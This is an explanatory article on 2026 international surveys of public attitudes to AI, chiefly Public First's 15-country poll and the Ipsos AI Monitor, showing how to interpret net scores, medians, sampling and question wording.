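# The 2026 survey of 15 countries that found AI among the public's top concerns

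## The finding and how to read a poll

In June 2026 Public First, a London research firm, published a survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) among more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Eight of the countries are advanced economies, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, and seven are emerging ones, such as India, Brazil and Nigeria. Just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Politico covered the survey on 15 June and GZERO Media (2026) on 22 June. Public First has no tie to Public First Action, a political group that the AI company Anthropic backs.

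A third is a high share for a question like this, because people spread their answers over many issues. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026), a regular survey in 30 countries by one of the largest polling companies, inflation was joint first in June 2026 with 32%. This doesn't show that AI had overtaken inflation, because the two firms polled different sets of countries and Public First asked about the next five years, which probably favours problems people expect to grow over ones they already have. GZERO Media's list of issues that ranked below AI does not include inflation, war or climate change.

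Nearly every figure in this field needs that sort of handling, and a few terms make it easier.

### Lists, open questions and salience

In a closed-list question, people choose their answers from a list the pollster supplies. For *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, the British polling company YouGov showed people a list of possible causes of human extinction and counted how many put each in their top three. Depending on the country, between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, and between 53% and 65% included nuclear war. International pollsters like closed lists because the answers are easy to count and the questions are easy to translate. But YouGov counted someone who thought AI was the fourth most likely cause the same way as someone who thought the idea absurd, and nobody could choose a cause that was missing from the list.

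The number of choices a poll allows affects its results as much as the list of issues does. Britain's Office for National Statistics lets people choose as many important national issues as they like, and in June 2026, 88% chose the cost of living. The figure for inflation in the Ipsos survey was 32%. Much of the gap may come from allowing unlimited choices rather than from greater worry.

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, and the pollster sorts the replies into categories. Gallup (2026), the American polling company, asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most important problem and sorted the answers into 12 categories. Economic issues led with a typical national share of 23%, followed by work and employment with 10%. The smaller categories that Gallup reported ranged from food and shelter at 3% to the media at less than 1%. AI did not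 come up often enough, or separately enough, to get its own category. Some people may well have mentioned it, since a reply such as "machines are taking our jobs" would fit under work.

Gallup's question tests fairly directly for salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly it ranks against others. Worry is what people express once a pollster has raised the subject, and it can be nearly universal while salience stays low. For example, when the ONS asked how AI could affect their lives for the worse, 81% of adults chose the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, and only 7% thought AI could have no negative impact on them. Yet the eight national issues that the ONS reported from the same survey, from the cost of living down to housing, do not include AI. One of the eight, employment, rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Fear of AI may account for part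 of that rise, but choosing "employment" doesn't show whether a respondent had AI in mind.

### Scores, shares and averages

Pollsters often report a net score, the percentage giving a positive answer minus the percentage giving a negative one. Public First did this for trust in AI models by country of origin. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports scores of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. A net score is useful for ranking but little else, because it hides how many people gave each answer. A score of +16 could come from 58% trust and 42% distrust, or from 20% trust and 4% distrust with everyone else undecided. Respondents also tended to trust models from their own country most, and Public First polled in Japan and the United States but not in China, so Chinese models did not get that advantage.

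A majority is more than half, whereas a plurality is only the largest share. The two are easy to confuse when a question has a "don't know" option. Public First also asked which country leads in AI. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that 40% of Canadians said China and 27% the United States, compared with 44% and 26% in Britain and 49% and 36% in Mexico. All three results are pluralities for China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported "a clear majority" for China in 11 of the 15 countries, including Canada and Britain. In Canada, people who chose the United States or said they didn't know together outnumbered those who chose China.

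Pollsters can combine results from many countries into one number in different ways. A country average is the mean of the national results, with each country counting equally, whatever its population. The FII Institute (2025), a foundation based in Riyadh, notes that the "global average" in its own 32-country survey is calculated this way, so New Zealand affects it as much as India does. A cross-country median is the middle value when the national results are put in order. Suppose AI worries 20% of people in one country, 30% in a second and 70% in a third. The country average is 40% and the median is 30%. If the third country has 80% of the combined population and the other two have 10% each, then 61% of all the people are worried. All three numbers are correct, but a careless writer could call any of them "global".

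Median percentages across countries need not add up to 100, because the middle country on one answer may not be the middle country on another. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, surveyed 25 countries about AI in daily life. The median share more concerned than excited was 34%, the share equally concerned and excited was 42%, and the share more excited than concerned was 16%. These add up to 92%, though some of the shortfall will be people who gave no answer. Pew summed up the result as more concern than excitement, which is fair as a comparison of 34% with 16%, but the most common answer was equal concern and excitement.

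### Who answers

An opt-in online panel is a group of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. YouGov ends its article on Western attitudes by inviting readers to join its panel and "get paid to share your thoughts", and anyone who joins may be included in a later poll. International surveys rely heavily on these panels. In 2024, Google commissioned a poll of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries. Ipsos (2025) combined its own panels with those of partner firms and with river sampling, which recruits people through links and advertisements while they are browsing.

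A probability sample is drawn at random, so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. The ONS survey comes close. In June 2026 its statisticians picked 8,710 households at random from people who had completed earlier official surveys, and 3,510 individuals replied, a response rate of 40%. Those who replied were not a random subset of those picked, and everyone who could be picked had already been willing to answer a survey. Most probability samples have similar problems. Their advantage over an opt-in panel is that the pollster knows whom the survey missed.

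Not all online polls are opt-in, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based online panel of American adults, which means that recruiters choose people at random and those who agree answer on a screen.

Every sample has too many of some people and too few of others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Imagine a town where half the adults are under 30 and half are 70 or over, and where each group answers as it did in the ONS survey, in which 47% of the younger group and 16% of the older agreed that AI would benefit them. A pollster who reaches 200 young people and 800 old ones gets a raw figure of 22%. If each young person counts as two and a half people and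 each old person as five-eighths of one, the figure rises to just under 32%, which is right for the town. Weighting works only if the 200 young people resemble the young people who did not answer. If they joined a panel because they enjoy new technology, weighting by age will give their enthusiasm even more influence on the result.

### Three questions in one headline

On 17 September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a report by Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, on a survey of 37 countries. Five days later Gallup, also with 37 countries, published an article by Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. A reader who saw only the titles might conclude that one of the two had made a mistake. But a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still be hopeful about it overall, and reports on AI polls regularly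 run together questions that are at least as far apart as these:

1. Does AI worry you?
2. Does AI worry you more than other things do?
3. Will AI do more good than harm?

Asked whether AI worries her, a bookkeeper in Kraków might say yes, because her employer has started putting invoices through a chatbot. Shown a list of issues for the next five years, she might pick AI and the price of housing as her top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy. Asked whether AI will do more good or harm, she might say more good, because she expects earlier cancer diagnoses and cheap tutoring for her children to outweigh what will happen to offices like hers. These answers don't contradict each other. The first would support an article about an anxious public, the second would put her among the third of Public First's respondents who picked AI as a top concern, and the last would support an article about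 optimism.

Her neighbour, who considers AI an overpriced fad, says no to all three. Reporting a low level of worry as enthusiasm would misrepresent people like him.

Many people must both see benefits in AI and worry about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI data, gives worldwide survey results for 2025 in which 59% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 52% said these products made them nervous. Because the two shares add up to 111%, at least 11% of respondents must have held both views, and the overlap could be as high as 52%. Ipsos, which ran that survey, reported a year later in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that excitement and nervousness had become almost equally common and that increasingly the same people felt both. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half the British public uses AI every week despite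 its concerns.

The third question can also be asked about the respondent personally or about AI's effects in general. In June 2026 the ONS asked adults in Great Britain whether AI would benefit them personally, and 36% agreed while 27% disagreed, a net score of +9. It also asked them to weigh AI's benefits against its risks in general. Only 13% saw more benefits, 38% saw more risks, and 43% thought the two were equal, a net score of −25. Citing only one of these results would make the same people look either mildly hopeful or distinctly gloomy.

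### What "AI" meant to respondents

People who answer a poll question about "AI" do not all have the same thing in mind. More than a billion people used AI products by 2026, and YouGov noted that ChatGPT alone had reached 810 million weekly users by November 2025. The ONS showed its respondents a definition that included voice assistants, music recommendations, chatbots, phones that unlock by recognising a face, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostic tools. Even so, 33% said they had not knowingly used AI in the past year, though many of them presumably own a phone with some of these features. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that 66% of respondents to a global study used AI regularly and on purpose, while about half said they did not understand it or know when it was in use. Many of Public First's respondents, by contrast, described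 scenarios in which AI takes control. Opinion also varies with the use. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports on 29 countries surveyed in a programme for 2024. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them. Respondents in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery.

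## Public First: AI among the top concerns in 15 countries

Public First polled in eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). These 15 countries hold about 40% of the world's population, and nearly half of those people live in India. The firm did not poll in China or any country in the Middle East.

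The country list comes from GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. GZERO Media, The Next Web, Wilkins and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce all give the number of countries polled, but none gives the fieldwork dates, the sample in each country, the interview method, the weighting or the name of any sponsor. The interviews were finished by 15 June 2026, when Politico published results. The poll covered 18,000 people, an average of about 1,200 per country. In a random sample of 1,200, a result of one third has a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points, so small differences between countries mean little.

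Public First's other work shows how it usually operates. In spring 2026 Google paid the firm to survey British adults about AI. *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026) describes two anonymous online surveys, of 5,583 and 2,019 adults. The firm weighted both by raking, which means adjusting the weights to match the population on one trait at a time and repeating the process until the sample matches on all of them at once. The traits were region, socio-economic grade, and age and gender combined, so young women had their own target. The firm also belongs to the British Polling Council, which requires members to disclose the questions and data tables behind the polls they make public. If Public First worked online in all 15 countries, its respondents probably resembled the adult population much more closely in Japan than in Nigeria, where many adults are not online.

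Public First ran a similar British survey two years before the 2026 one, and ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) names the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, as its partner. One of the Center's analysts wrote the foreword to the resulting report, *What does the public think about AI?* by Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), and argued that widespread adoption of AI would need broad public acceptance. A partner with that outlook has no obvious reason to want alarming results. But the articles on the 2026 survey don't mention the Center, so it may not have been involved.

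### The concerns question

Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The plural "concerns" means that people could name more than one, but GZERO Media doesn't report how many, or how many issues they had to choose from. Without both numbers, it's hard to tell whether a third is high. If everyone picked three issues at random from a list of nine, each issue would get about a third of respondents. With a list of 20, each would get about 15%, so a third would be well above chance.

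AI's rank among the issues is more reliable than its percentage, because the same rules applied to every issue on the list. However, the issues known to have ranked below it were not the hardest to outrank. "Energy security" and "geopolitical rivalries" are policy terms, and someone who fears high fuel bills or a war might not recognize those fears in them. Immigration dominates politics in some of the 15 countries but hardly features in others, which lowers its overall score, while AI is a current topic in all of them.

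GZERO Media does not name the concerns that ranked above AI. It opens its article by saying that inflation, war and climate change worry the world "and now, artificial intelligence". Those three are the likeliest candidates, but it gives no scores for them. Its headline accurately calls AI "a top global concern", though nothing in the coverage supports calling it *the* top concern.

The headline figure also has no breakdown by country, so it can't show whether the countries most pessimistic about AI are also the ones that rank it highest as a concern. A third overall could mean about a third in every country, or half in some and a fifth in others.

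"AI development" is an ambiguous concern, so the people who chose it may not all be worried about AI. One person could choose it because she fears losing her job or fears machines escaping human control, while another, in Jakarta, could choose it because he thinks Indonesia is falling behind and wants more AI development. GZERO Media treats the answer as an anxiety, and for most people it probably was, but some may have chosen AI simply because they think it will be important.

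Respondents thought AI was important. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, 46% said it had already transformed the world and 45% said it would do so in the future. These two groups may overlap. The Chamber also writes that AI came out as the most impactful technology, which suggests that respondents may have gone through a list of technologies, choosing first the ones that had transformed the world and then the ones that would. In that case, many could have chosen AI both times, and the two figures should not be added together. If they were instead alternative answers to one question, only 9% of respondents said anything else.

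Public First's summary, which GZERO Media quotes, is that "AIs might be tools, but almost nobody treats them as a dishwasher." The firm's British respondents were already close to this view in 2024, when Dupont and colleagues asked them which past technology was closest to AI in importance. They chose the computer or the internet, and rated AI well above social media but below electricity and the printing press.

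### What people feared

According to GZERO Media, the most common fears included losing jobs to AI, humans losing control of the most advanced systems, and criminals or others misusing the technology. It also says that many respondents "described" scenarios in which AI "takes control", which suggests that the survey asked an open-ended question. "Many" doesn't specify what share of respondents gave such answers.

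"Takes control" could also mean several things. Some people presumably meant a superintelligence that overpowers humanity. Others may have meant, for example, software that decides who gets a loan, or a society so dependent on AI that nobody can switch it off. Whoever sorted the answers had to decide whether to group all of these together.

Americans, by contrast, worried most about misinformation, deepfakes and job loss, as Dahlkamp reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), which also describes growing worry about the resources that AI consumes. Loss of control does not appear among the leading American concerns. Americans may fear it less than people elsewhere, but the difference could also come from how the questions were asked. Deepfakes are an easy choice from a pollster's list because most people have seen one, but people asked to describe what frightens them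 are more likely to tell a story, such as the AI takeover familiar from decades of films.

Earlier surveys by the firm fit this explanation. In Britain in 2024, Dupont and colleagues showed people a range of harms. People knew most about unemployment but worried most about fake images or videos made to damage someone's reputation. A year later in the United States, misinformation came first, although Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) adds that most of the other risks "weren't far behind". When the scores are that close, a small change to the list could easily put a different fear on top.

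In the 2024 British survey, 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment, but only 24% expected their own job to disappear entirely. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the likelihood that an AI or robot could do their job as well as they did within 20 years at 4.3 on average. The average was 5.22 among those aged 18 to 24 and 2.99 among those aged 65 and over, many of whom had no job.

In 2024, 40% of the British public did not know that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence, and only 21% thought that trying to do so was a good idea. Yet 47% thought AI could reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, about the same as the year before. Many of them may not have known that anyone was aiming for superintelligence.

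### Whether AI will make society better

Public First also asked whether AI would make things better or worse for society. In GZERO Media's ranking of the countries by net score, the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity.

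The division is mostly between rich countries and poorer ones. Singapore is an exception, as it is one of the richest countries in the survey, but Dahlkamp groups it with India as a place where the belief that AI will benefit society is widespread and persistent. GZERO Media's ranking covers nine of the 15 countries and leaves out Japan, Poland, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.

In 2026, 31% of Americans said AI would make society better and 40% said worse, a net score of −9. Only Canada could have scored lower, so every other country must have been at −9 or above. Even in the United States, public opinion was divided and leaned towards pessimism, but it was far from hostile. Besides the 31% who expected AI to improve society, more than a quarter didn't choose better or worse.

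Britain seems to have moved in the same direction. Dupont and colleagues found in 2024 that Britons were "moderately more likely" to have positive expectations of AI than negative ones, though many were unsure or expected no effect on themselves. By 2026 Britain was among the five most negative countries in the survey. The change may look larger than it was, because some 2024 coverage overstated how positive Britons were. ITIF wrote that they were "more likely than not" to think AI would make things better, which implies more than half. The report's foreword also mentions a majority who were optimistic about AI, but its 53% figure was for optimism about technology in general.

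### The American trend

Public First asked Americans the better-or-worse question about themselves, society and the next generation every year from 2024 to 2026. The table below shows the society figures, which Dahlkamp gives for all three years. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

| AI's effect on society, US respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 39% | 40% | 31% |
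| Worse | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| Neither of these | 27% | 24% | 29% |
| Net score | +5 | +4 | −9 |

The net score barely changed between 2024 and 2025, then fell by 13 points the next year. The share who answered "better" dropped by nine points, while the share who answered "worse" rose by four and the share who gave neither answer rose by five. At least some Americans seem to have stopped expecting good things from AI without concluding that it would do harm.

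People were more hopeful about their own lives, though the net score fell from +15 in 2024 to +5 in 2026. The score for the next generation fell from +10 to −4. An American who thought AI would be useful to her, bad for the country and slightly bad for her children would therefore be quite typical of the survey.

The Next Web overlooked these differences when it reported that the balance of American feeling about AI had gone from strongly positive two years earlier to "barely positive now". That roughly describes the scores for people's own lives, but the balance had turned negative for society and the next generation.

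Dahlkamp singles out young Americans. Among those aged 18 to 24, the net score for society fell 17 points, from +4 in 2025 to −13 in 2026. The score for Americans of all ages also started at +4 and fell 13 points, to −9, so young people were no more hopeful than the public as a whole in 2025 and only slightly more pessimistic in 2026.

The number of young people in the survey was probably small as well. If the American sample was about 1,200 and one in eight was aged 18 to 24, the 2026 figure is based on about 150 people. For a random sample that size, the margin of error is around 14 points on a net score and about 20 points on a change between two such samples. A larger American sample would narrow both margins, and Dahlkamp reports that young people in Britain showed much the same trend, which makes a fluke less likely. So young Americans very probably became more pessimistic, as other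 Americans did, but the evidence that they changed more than older Americans is weak.

The Next Web also reports that "net positivity" among Britons aged 18 to 24 fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. If this were a net score like the others, positive young Britons would still have outnumbered negative ones by 46 points, which is hard to reconcile with a trend like the American one. Pollsters also use "net" for a subtotal, such as everyone who gave any of several positive answers. A subtotal or a different question would explain the number.

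### China, the United States and trust

More people named the United States than China as the leader in AI in the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. China had pluralities in the other 11 countries, which The Next Web mistook for "a clear majority", probably by leaving out people who named neither country. Excluding the 30% of Britons who named neither raises China's share in Britain from 44% to 63%. The same calculation gives China 60% in Canada and France, which had identical results. Germans were the least likely to name the United States, at 23%.

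Among Americans, 51% said their own country was ahead in AI, 24% said China and 25% didn't know. Wilkins found it telling that nearly half "were down on" American AI, but that figure includes the people who answered "don't know", who didn't express a low opinion of it.

Public First's own figures for Americans also don't support the coverage's presentation of China's lead as a growing consensus. In 2025, just over a quarter of Americans believed China had already taken the lead, slightly more than the 24% in 2026. In another American survey, which the South China Morning Post covered, only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats named the United States as the leader. The wide gap between those figures and Public First's 51% must come mostly from differences in the questions or the answers on offer. Dahlkamp writes that the survey calls into question whether the United States will advance fast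 enough to stay ahead of China, but polls of the public measure impressions and can't establish whether it will.

The ranking for trust was different, with Japanese models first, American models second and Chinese models tenth. American models had a net score of +16. The Next Web reports that 19% of people outside the United States distrusted them, so about 35% must have trusted them and nearly half did neither. More people had strong opinions about Chinese models, with high levels of both trust and distrust.

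Distrust had a limited effect on which models people used. Over 75% of respondents considered it important that their data not go abroad, but most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Support for a pause

The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quotes Public First as finding that "a majority in nearly every country" clearly wanted AI development to pause. The Chamber does not give the percentages or the question wording, or name the countries that were exceptions.

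The wording could change the result a great deal. A pause might last six months or 20 years, cover only the largest models or all AI research, and bind every country or only the respondent's own. Someone who supports a short worldwide halt on the most powerful systems might strongly oppose her own government stopping alone. If the question specified none of this, people who want very different pauses could all have answered yes.

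Public First's earlier surveys suggest that such details matter. In the 2024 British poll, majorities supported several AI policies, including labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for AI companies. Banning new research into AI was the only policy tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one. Dupont and colleagues also asked people to choose between keeping Britain at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development.

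The American results from 2025 were similar. Public First found Americans torn over whether AI development could be slowed, and whether slowing it would be worthwhile if China took the lead as a result. Trump voters were more likely than others to support slowing AI research, while Democrats were more supportive of government safety nets. Americans liked a wide range of AI policies in the abstract, but were less enthusiastic than before about introducing specific ones immediately.

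In 2024 Public First found that a ban on AI research was unpopular in Britain, and in 2026 it found that a pause in AI development was popular in almost every country it surveyed. Public opinion may have shifted, and the American figures on AI and society make that plausible. But the questions also differed, since a pause is milder than a ban and development is not the same as research. Americans made a similar distinction in June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules.

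Support for a pause is also a poor measure of pessimism. "Nearly every country" must include at least some of the places where people expected AI to improve society, such as Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil. Large numbers of people there apparently wanted AI to slow down and also thought it would do good. People can expect a technology to be beneficial and still want it checked for safety first. Similarly, an American survey in August 2026 found that 78% of people who used AI a few times a week supported a pause (Just Capital, 2026). Less frequent users were less likely to support one, mainly because more of them were unsure.

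The other international evidence on a pause that people might cite is *Existential threats*, a summary of public attitudes from The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. In August 2024 the consultancy Portland surveyed people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States, all of which are also among Public First's 15 countries. *Existential threats* gives a total of 10,659 respondents, but its five national samples, of 2,041 to 2,129 people each, add up to 10,452.

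In this poll, 60% of respondents saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 76% for climate change. Eighty-one per cent worried about losing jobs to automation, 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI, and 65% wanted more international governance of AI. Twenty-nine per cent said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI, so some of those who called it a threat may have had only a vague idea why.

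The Elders' figures on support for a pause come from a review of other organisations' surveys, not from the 10,659 interviews in this poll. The review found that 68% of French respondents and 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause, and that 55% of Taiwanese aged 30 and under supported a government-imposed moratorium. None of these three places was among the five that Portland polled, and The Elders' summary does not name the original surveys.

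The borrowed figures show that Public First was not the first to find majorities for stopping, at least for a while. The Chinese result appears under a heading about optimism, which is consistent with hopeful people also wanting a pause. France is the only one of the three places that Public First also polled, and according to The Elders' summary, the French wanted a pause because of AI's disruptive effect on work and surveillance. If the original question included those reasons, respondents read or heard an argument for a pause before saying whether they wanted one.

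## Ipsos AI Monitor: excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

Public First found more optimism about AI in emerging economies than in most rich ones, and the Ipsos AI Monitor, a longer-running series, shows a similar pattern. Ipsos has run the survey five times since late 2021, each time asking people in about 30 countries how they feel about products and services that use AI. It published the latest wave on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks before Politico covered the Public First survey. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that, on average across 32 countries, 51% of people said such products made them excited and 50% said they made them nervous.

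Ipsos also concluded that, on average, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and saw more benefits, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The detailed results for 2025 support the conclusion about Asia and Latin America, with a few exceptions. They also show more nervousness in the English-speaking countries, but not in most of continental Europe.

### How the Monitor works

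For the 2025 wave, Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults under 75 online in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. The countries were seven in Asia (India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand), six in Latin America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru), ten in continental Europe, five English-speaking ones, and South Africa and Türkiye. The list changes a little from wave to wave, and the 32 countries in 2026 included New Zealand. All the averages are country averages.

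The national samples averaged about 770 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because online samples aren't random. Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) warns that in 14 of that year's 31 countries the people it interviewed were more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population. Those 14 were Ireland, Romania, South Africa, Türkiye, every Latin American country in the survey except Argentina, and every Asian one except Japan and South Korea.

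Respondents say how much they agree or disagree with a series of statements. The three that matter most here all begin with the words "Products and services using artificial intelligence", and they end in different ways:

- "make me excited"
- "make me nervous"
- "have more benefits than drawbacks"

The percentage that Ipsos reports for each statement combines people who agree strongly with people who agree only somewhat, so someone mildly pleased with a translation app counts as "excited" just as a strong enthusiast does. The first wave, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), introduced the statements by defining AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence".

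All three statements are about products and services. A person who likes her chatbot but expects AI to cause mass unemployment could truthfully say that AI products don't make her nervous. She might be much more pessimistic in answering Public First's question about whether AI would make society better or worse, because that question also covers effects like unemployment.

### Asia and Latin America, country by country

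The table shows 12 of the 30 countries in 2025.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 85% |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | 67% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 48% |
| Mexico | 65% | 54% | 70% |
| Chile | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| Argentina | 43% | 46% | 57% |
| Poland | 49% | 40% | 50% |
| Germany | 45% | 46% | 49% |
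| France | 40% | 50% | 41% |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 42% |
| Canada | 31% | 64% | 40% |
| *30-country average* | *52%* | *53%* | *56%* |

The average share of excited people was 69% in the seven Asian countries and 57% in the six Latin American ones, compared with 42% in continental Europe and 37% in the five English-speaking countries. The statement about benefits and drawbacks gives almost the same ranking, with averages of 70%, 63%, 47% and 44%, in the same order.

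Nervousness followed a different pattern, averaging between 49% and 52% in Asia, Latin America and continental Europe, and 64% in the English-speaking countries. Germans and Italians were less excited than Thais, but also less nervous. Ipsos noted in 2025 that European countries combined middling excitement with less nervousness than the English-speaking ones. The 2026 statement that groups Europe with North America leaves out this difference.

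Japan is the clearest exception in Asia. Its shares of people who were excited and who saw more benefits than drawbacks were both below the 30-country average. It was also by far the least nervous country, although its nervousness has risen in every wave with national figures, from 20% in late 2021 to 29% in 2025. In 2025, 46% of Japanese respondents said they were excited, a higher share than in any English-speaking country, so Ipsos goes a little too far in describing the Japanese as neither excited nor nervous. But at least a quarter must have agreed with neither statement, because the two shares add up to only 75%.

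Indians were among the more excited respondents, but they were also the second most nervous, after Australians. In Latin America, Chile and Argentina had more nervous people than excited ones. Argentina's result may not last, since its share of excited people rose from 46% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and then fell to 43%. Poland and Italy were exceptions in Europe, with more excited people than nervous ones.

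These results cover only part of Asia. Four of the seven Asian countries are in South-East Asia, and those four were the most excited as a group. China took part in the first wave, when 78% of respondents there saw more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country. It isn't in the published results for 2025, but Ipsos gave Stanford HAI Chinese data for that year, which put China and Indonesia at the top for excitement. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam and the Philippines are missing altogether. A broader Asia-Pacific grouping would include Australia, where 40% were excited and 67% nervous.

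The sampling problem is more serious, because the countries with unrepresentative samples are mostly those with high excitement. Of the 13 countries with above-average excitement in 2025, all but South Korea were on Ipsos' warning list from 2023. The bias probably makes these countries look more enthusiastic than they are, because more educated people tend to be more excited. In 2023, 59% of the most educated respondents were excited, compared with 47% of the least educated.

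That 12-point difference is too small to explain all of the 27-point gap between Asia and continental Europe. However, it compares only people who answered the survey, and people who never go online may differ from them by more than graduates differ from school leavers.

Argentina, Japan and South Korea were the only Asian and Latin American countries not on the warning list. As a rough check, their averages alone were 53% for excitement and 57% for benefits, still about 11 points above continental Europe on each measure. This difference is much smaller than the full regional gap, and most of it comes from South Korea. Three countries are too few to settle the question, and there are also economic and cultural explanations for the wider gap, which a later section discusses.

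In all 30 countries, at least as many people agreed as disagreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Canada had the lowest score for benefits, with 40% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. Americans were also split, with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Public First's American results for the same year were almost as evenly divided.

### Why excitement and nervousness are not opposites

Ipsos drew two main conclusions for 2026, that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost level worldwide and that people increasingly feel both. The averages of 51% and 50% establish the first but not the second, since they are consistent with anywhere from 1% to 50% of people feeling both.

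In 2026, according to Ipsos, 56% of people under 35 were excited and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% must have felt both. The minimum was far higher in some countries. In Thailand in 2025, 79% were excited and 58% were nervous, so at least 37% felt both. The minimum was 32% in Malaysia and 30% in India. Mixed feelings were therefore common in several of the countries cited as evidence of Asian optimism.

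The published averages don't show whether people who are both excited and nervous are becoming more common. The two averages added up to 106% in 2023 and 101% in 2026, so the smallest possible overlap has shrunk, but the actual overlap could still have grown. Ipsos can check this by matching each person's two answers.

There is better evidence that excitement and nervousness are separate feelings rather than opposite ends of one scale. If they were opposites, the most excited countries would be the least nervous. Across the 30 countries in 2025, the correlation between the two was about −0.14, where −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises, 0 means they are unrelated, and +1 means they rise together. Stanford HAI plotted the same survey and likewise concluded that the two "do not align closely". The correlation between excitement and seeing more benefits than drawbacks was about 0.96,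 so those two statements come close to measuring the same thing.

In the 2023 Ipsos results, excitement fell with age, while nervousness barely differed between generations. Excitement was 64% in Generation Z, the youngest group, 60% among millennials, 51% in Generation X and 38% among baby boomers. Nervousness was 51% in Generation Z and 52% in each of the other groups.

Some groups were both more positive and more nervous about AI than average. In late 2021, Ipsos found that 63% of business owners saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 52% of all respondents. Business owners were also more nervous, at 48% compared with 39%. Perhaps people who have to decide whether to buy the technology think harder about its benefits and risks.

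The two can also rise together over time. In France, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 31% in late 2021 to 41% in 2025, while the share who are nervous about it rose from 32% to 50%. Reporting only one of these changes would give a misleading picture of French opinion.

Subtracting nervousness from excitement therefore does not measure optimism. In 2025, Japan would score +17, Mexico +11 and India 0, which would make the Japanese appear keener on AI than Mexicans or Indians when they were only less nervous about it.

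### Five waves of results

The averages have moved very little since 2023. Britain's have moved more, and the table shows both.

| Wave | Average: excited | Average: nervous | Britain: excited | Britain: nervous | Britain: more benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | not asked | 39% | not asked | 50% | 38% |
| 2023 | 54% | 52% | 42% | 65% | 46% |
| 2024 | 53% | 50% | 38% | 64% | 46% |
| 2025 | 52% | 53% | 37% | 61% | 43% |
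| 2026 | 51% | 50% | 29% | 62% | 38% |

The one large change in the averages is the rise in nervousness between the first two waves. Ipsos labels these waves 2022 and 2023, but it conducted the interviews in November and December 2021 and in May and June 2023. It reports a rise of 12 or 13 points. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia dropped out after the first wave and other countries joined, but this accounts for little of the rise. In the 25 countries surveyed both times, the average still rose by 11 points, from 40% to 51%.

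Nervousness rose in all 25 countries (Ipsos, 2024), but by very different amounts. It went from 26% to 50% in Italy and from 32% to 52% in France, but only from 52% to 53% in South Africa. Many of the countries with large rises had started low, so the differences between countries narrowed.

Ipsos attributes the jump to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, which it likens to an earthquake. The timing fits, but there were no interviews during the 18 months between the two waves, so the series can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual, or whether it began before ChatGPT. The first wave also had no question about excitement, which may have jumped as well. The average share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose slightly, from 52% to 54%.

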